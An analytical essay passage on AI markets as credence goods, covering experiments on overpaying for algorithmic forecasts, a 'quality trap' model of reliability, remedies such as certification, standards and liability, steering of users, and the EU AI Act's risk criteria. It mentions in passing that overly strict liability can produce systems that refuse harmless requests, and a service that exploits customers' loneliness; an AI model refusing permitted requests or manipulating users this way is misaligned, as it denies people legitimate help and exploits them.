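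For market accountability, the accuracy score matters more than the amount people delegated. When three systems were lemons, showing the score cut the lemons' share of the business from about a third to about a twentieth. A real provider of lemons would therefore have a strong reason to improve, but it could raise its test score without improving its poor data. Providers would put their effort into whatever users could see, much as teachers focus on test results when their pay depends on them.

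### Paying for forecasts that don't help

People with full disclosure used good AI too little. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, found people making the opposite mistake.

In the first experiment, 311 students at the University of Osaka looked at a year of prices for an unnamed stock and predicted its price 30 days later. They earned 20 points for a perfect forecast and lost one for each percentage point of error. Students could then buy somebody else's forecast and revise their own. They named the most they would pay, up to 10 points, and the computer drew a random price for the forecast. If that price was within their limit, they bought the forecast at that price. Under this rule, people do best by naming what they think the forecast is worth.

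| Source of the forecast | Average limit | Highest limit at which buyers would have broken even | Average change in points for buyers, after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning algorithm | 4.97 | 0 | −3.08 |
| Average of 198 professional analysts | 4.21 | 1.94 | −2.17 |
| Average of 233 students | 3.02 | 1.11 | −1.43 |

Students offered the most for the algorithm, whose forecasts were the worst of the three forecasters'. When they set their first limit, they knew nothing about any forecaster's record, so they had to rely on reputation. They also offered too much for a second set of forecasts, after seeing how the first set had turned out.

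The second experiment gave its 201 participants much better conditions for learning. They set a new limit in each of 20 rounds. After every round they saw the advice, the true price, and how many points they would have gained or lost by following the advice completely, even if they hadn't bought it. Their limits fell by about 0.04 points a round for the algorithm and 0.03 for the experts. Over 20 rounds, that is a drop of less than one point from a typical first limit of between three and four, and people were still overpaying at the end.

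Hanaki and colleagues found that participants offered more for the algorithm when its advice had made their earlier forecasts more accurate, but their offers didn't depend on whether the improvement had been worth the price. The advice became less useful because participants' own forecasts improved by about two points between the first ten rounds and the last ten. In the second half, the algorithm no longer measurably improved their forecasts.

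Stock prices are unusually hard to learn from because even good advice often turns out wrong. In the dot-counting experiment, where the algorithm always erred in the same direction, people with feedback learned much faster. But many real services resemble the stock forecasts. A subscriber to an investment app gets noisy results and may never see what their own guesses would have earned, so they could keep paying for years without being helped.

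### Why a company may not build the better system

So far, the quality of the systems has been fixed and only the users have had choices. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to make their AI reliable. A reliable system makes fewer errors, but it is slower and costs more to build and run. Its maker can buy truthful certification, but only some users understand it. The rest choose by price, speed and habit.

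Leaving out the cost of certification, a company that builds a reliable system while its rival doesn't will earn

Profit = (3t + λv − l − c)² / 18t − F

for each user in the market. The letters stand for the following:

- t is how strongly users prefer one company for other reasons, such as being used to its product.
- λ is the share of users who understand the evidence of reliability.
- v is what fewer errors are worth to a user.
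- l is what the slower speed costs a user.
- c is the extra cost of running the reliable system.
- F is the cost of developing it, divided by the number of users in the market.

Suppose t is €10, v is €12, l is €2, c is €1 and F is €3. If neither company builds a reliable system, each earns t/2, or €5.

| Users who understand the evidence | Price of the reliable system | Price of the other | Reliable system's market share | Its maker's profit |
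|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10 | €11 | 45% | €1.05 |
| Half | €12 | €9 | 55% | €3.05 |
| All | €14 | €7 | 65% | €5.45 |

When half the users understand the evidence, a company that builds the reliable system earns €3.05 instead of €5, so neither company builds it. A company would earn more by building it only if at least about 91% of users understood. Even when half do, one reliable system would leave users and companies together about €1.93 per user better off. Users who don't understand the evidence would also suffer fewer errors, but they won't pay extra for a benefit they can't see. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

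In this trap, nobody makes the good product, so users never see a better system that would show them what they are missing. This differs from Akerlof's spiral, where good products already exist and then disappear.

### Certification, minimum standards and liability

Zhang and colleagues use the model to compare three remedies that people often treat as interchangeable.

Certification works by informing users' choices. In the example, a label that everybody understood would raise the reliable company's profit to €5.45, enough to make the system worth building. A technical report that only experts could read would change little. In the market with lemons, a simple accuracy score likewise helped people avoid most bad systems. However, a high score in that market could be misleading, whereas the model assumes that certificates are always truthful.

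A minimum standard bans the unreliable system. In the example, it would leave users and companies €3 per user better off, even after both companies paid to develop a reliable system. If development cost €5 per user instead of €3, they would be €1 per user worse off. The standard would also do harm where errors hardly matter, such as brainstorming ideas for a party, by forcing people to use a slower and more expensive system. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend standards for particular uses, such as medicine, rather than for all AI.

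Liability changes the companies' costs directly. Suppose an unreliable system would lead to €5 more in damages per user than a reliable one. The company that built the reliable system would then earn about €5.02, slightly more than if it had kept its system unreliable, even though only half the users understood the evidence. Liability works only if somebody discovers an error and traces it to the provider. Liability that is too strict can keep new companies out of the market or lead to systems that refuse harmless requests.

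The model is purely theoretical, and these numbers are only illustrative. As in the model, liability improved the market in the experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter when competition alone did not. However, the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on civil liability for AI, according to *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), which cites the EU's Official Journal of October 2025. People harmed by AI in Europe must therefore rely on more general liability law.

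A provider can also accept liability voluntarily. *Three Ceilings* (2026) summarises older research in economics showing that a warranty can signal quality that buyers can't observe. Suppose a provider promises €100 for every wrong answer. The promise costs €1 per answer if 1% of its answers are wrong and €10 if 10% are, so a bad provider can't easily copy it. But this works only if users notice the errors. If they notice only one in twenty of the wrong answers, the bad provider pays only about €0.50 per answer, and the promise is a much weaker signal of quality.

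Regulators could also require providers to disclose a system's objective. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested this in an experimental market for credence goods where human experts could choose an AI's objective. According to *Three Ceilings*, markets where experts served customers through AI did better than human-only markets when the rules required transparency, but not when experts could obscure what the AI was doing. Schleef's subjects had no such information about the two algorithms, and it might have helped them more than another ten rounds of experience.

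Easier checking doesn't always leave users better off. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a customer who can pay to check an expert's recommendation. If checking is prohibitively expensive, the customer wastefully rejects some recommendations and gains nothing overall. If checking is free, the expert can charge the full value of the service, and the customer again gains nothing. Customers benefit only when the cost of checking is between these extremes. The model has a single expert, and a competitor would probably limit the price. Still, it suggests that a regulator who makes a monopolist's service easy to check may also have to watch its prices.

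### Satisfied users who are steered, and people who never chose

A regulator who used evaluability as the test for light regulation would leave a system to the market if users could judge it. This approach would miss two kinds of problem even if users judged perfectly.

Lanzing's argument about autonomy, which Krafft and colleagues cite, concerns how a system influences people rather than what it gives them. A clothes service might use a customer's messages to learn when they feel lonely, and send a box on those evenings because they return fewer clothes then. The customer likes the clothes and would recommend the service, even though it exploited their loneliness to make the sale.

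It is hard to say where such steering becomes objectionable, since shop assistants also flatter customers and know when to offer a second pair of shoes. One reasonable test is whether customers would object if they knew how the service worked. Many people would probably accept a reminder before winter but not a box timed to arrive when they are lonely. Customers can't apply this test while the method is hidden, so regulators have a reason to ask about a provider's methods even where users are good judges of the product. For clothes, though, requiring providers to disclose their methods might be enough.

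The other problem is that a system may harm people who don't use it. Suppose a route planner saves each driver two minutes by sending them through a quiet residential street. Drivers can see that they arrive earlier and are right to prefer this planner. The residents get the noise and danger, and they can't stop the traffic by switching planners themselves. A competitor that avoids the street will lose drivers to the faster planner. When users judge the planners' speed more accurately, more of them choose the one that causes the harm, which makes the harm worse.

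The same thing happens when an organisation buys a system and uses it on other people. An employer can compare two screening tools and cancel the worse contract, so the market for the software may be competitive. But competition will serve the employer's interest in saving time before the applicants' interest in an accurate decision.

Krafft and colleagues can answer the second objection more easily than the first. They leave a system to the market only if the harm it could do is negligible, and they count harm to society as well as to individuals. The route planner would therefore fail their test. A clothes service that exploits loneliness might pass it, unless a regulator counted the loss of autonomy as harm.

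### How others sort systems by risk

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by what organisations use them for, and an annex lists the high-risk uses. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses in the areas the annex already covers, if they are at least as risky as those listed. Several of the criteria the Commission must consider under Article 7 resemble the questions that Krafft and colleagues ask.

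| Question from Krafft and colleagues | Nearest criterion in Article 7 |
|---|---|
| How much harm could the system do? | How severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or one group in particular |
| Can people choose another system? | Whether people depend on the result because they can't reasonably opt out |
| Does a human review the decisions? | How autonomously the system acts, and whether a human can override it |
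| Can people judge the system from its outputs? | No direct equivalent; an imbalance of power or knowledge between the organisation and the people affected comes closest |

Another criterion in Article 7 is how easily people can correct or reverse a result. The box of clothes does very well on this criterion because the customer can send everything back. A regulator can check whether returns are free much more easily than whether customers are good judges of the service. But reversibility only helps people who notice that something is wrong. A patient with no reason to doubt a scan result, for example, is unlikely to ask for a second opinion. Reversibility therefore can't replace evaluability entirely.

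The lack of a direct question about whether people can judge a system's outputs matters less for the uses Article 7 is meant to cover. If a system could wrongly deny people a job or medical care, there is a case for scrutiny even if some of them could recognise a mistake. The question matters more for lower-risk uses, where a regulator has to decide whether competition is enough to discipline providers.

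A risk matrix from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, lists a dating app as an example of an opaque but low-risk system. People can judge the results of an opaque system, and the app's users can judge a date without knowing how the software chose it. But after a year of disappointing dates, they can't tell whether the app is bad at matching, they have been unlucky, or the app is holding back promising matches to keep them paying. The app is therefore hard to evaluate as well as opaque, and the case for regulating it lightly depends on the low risk of harm.
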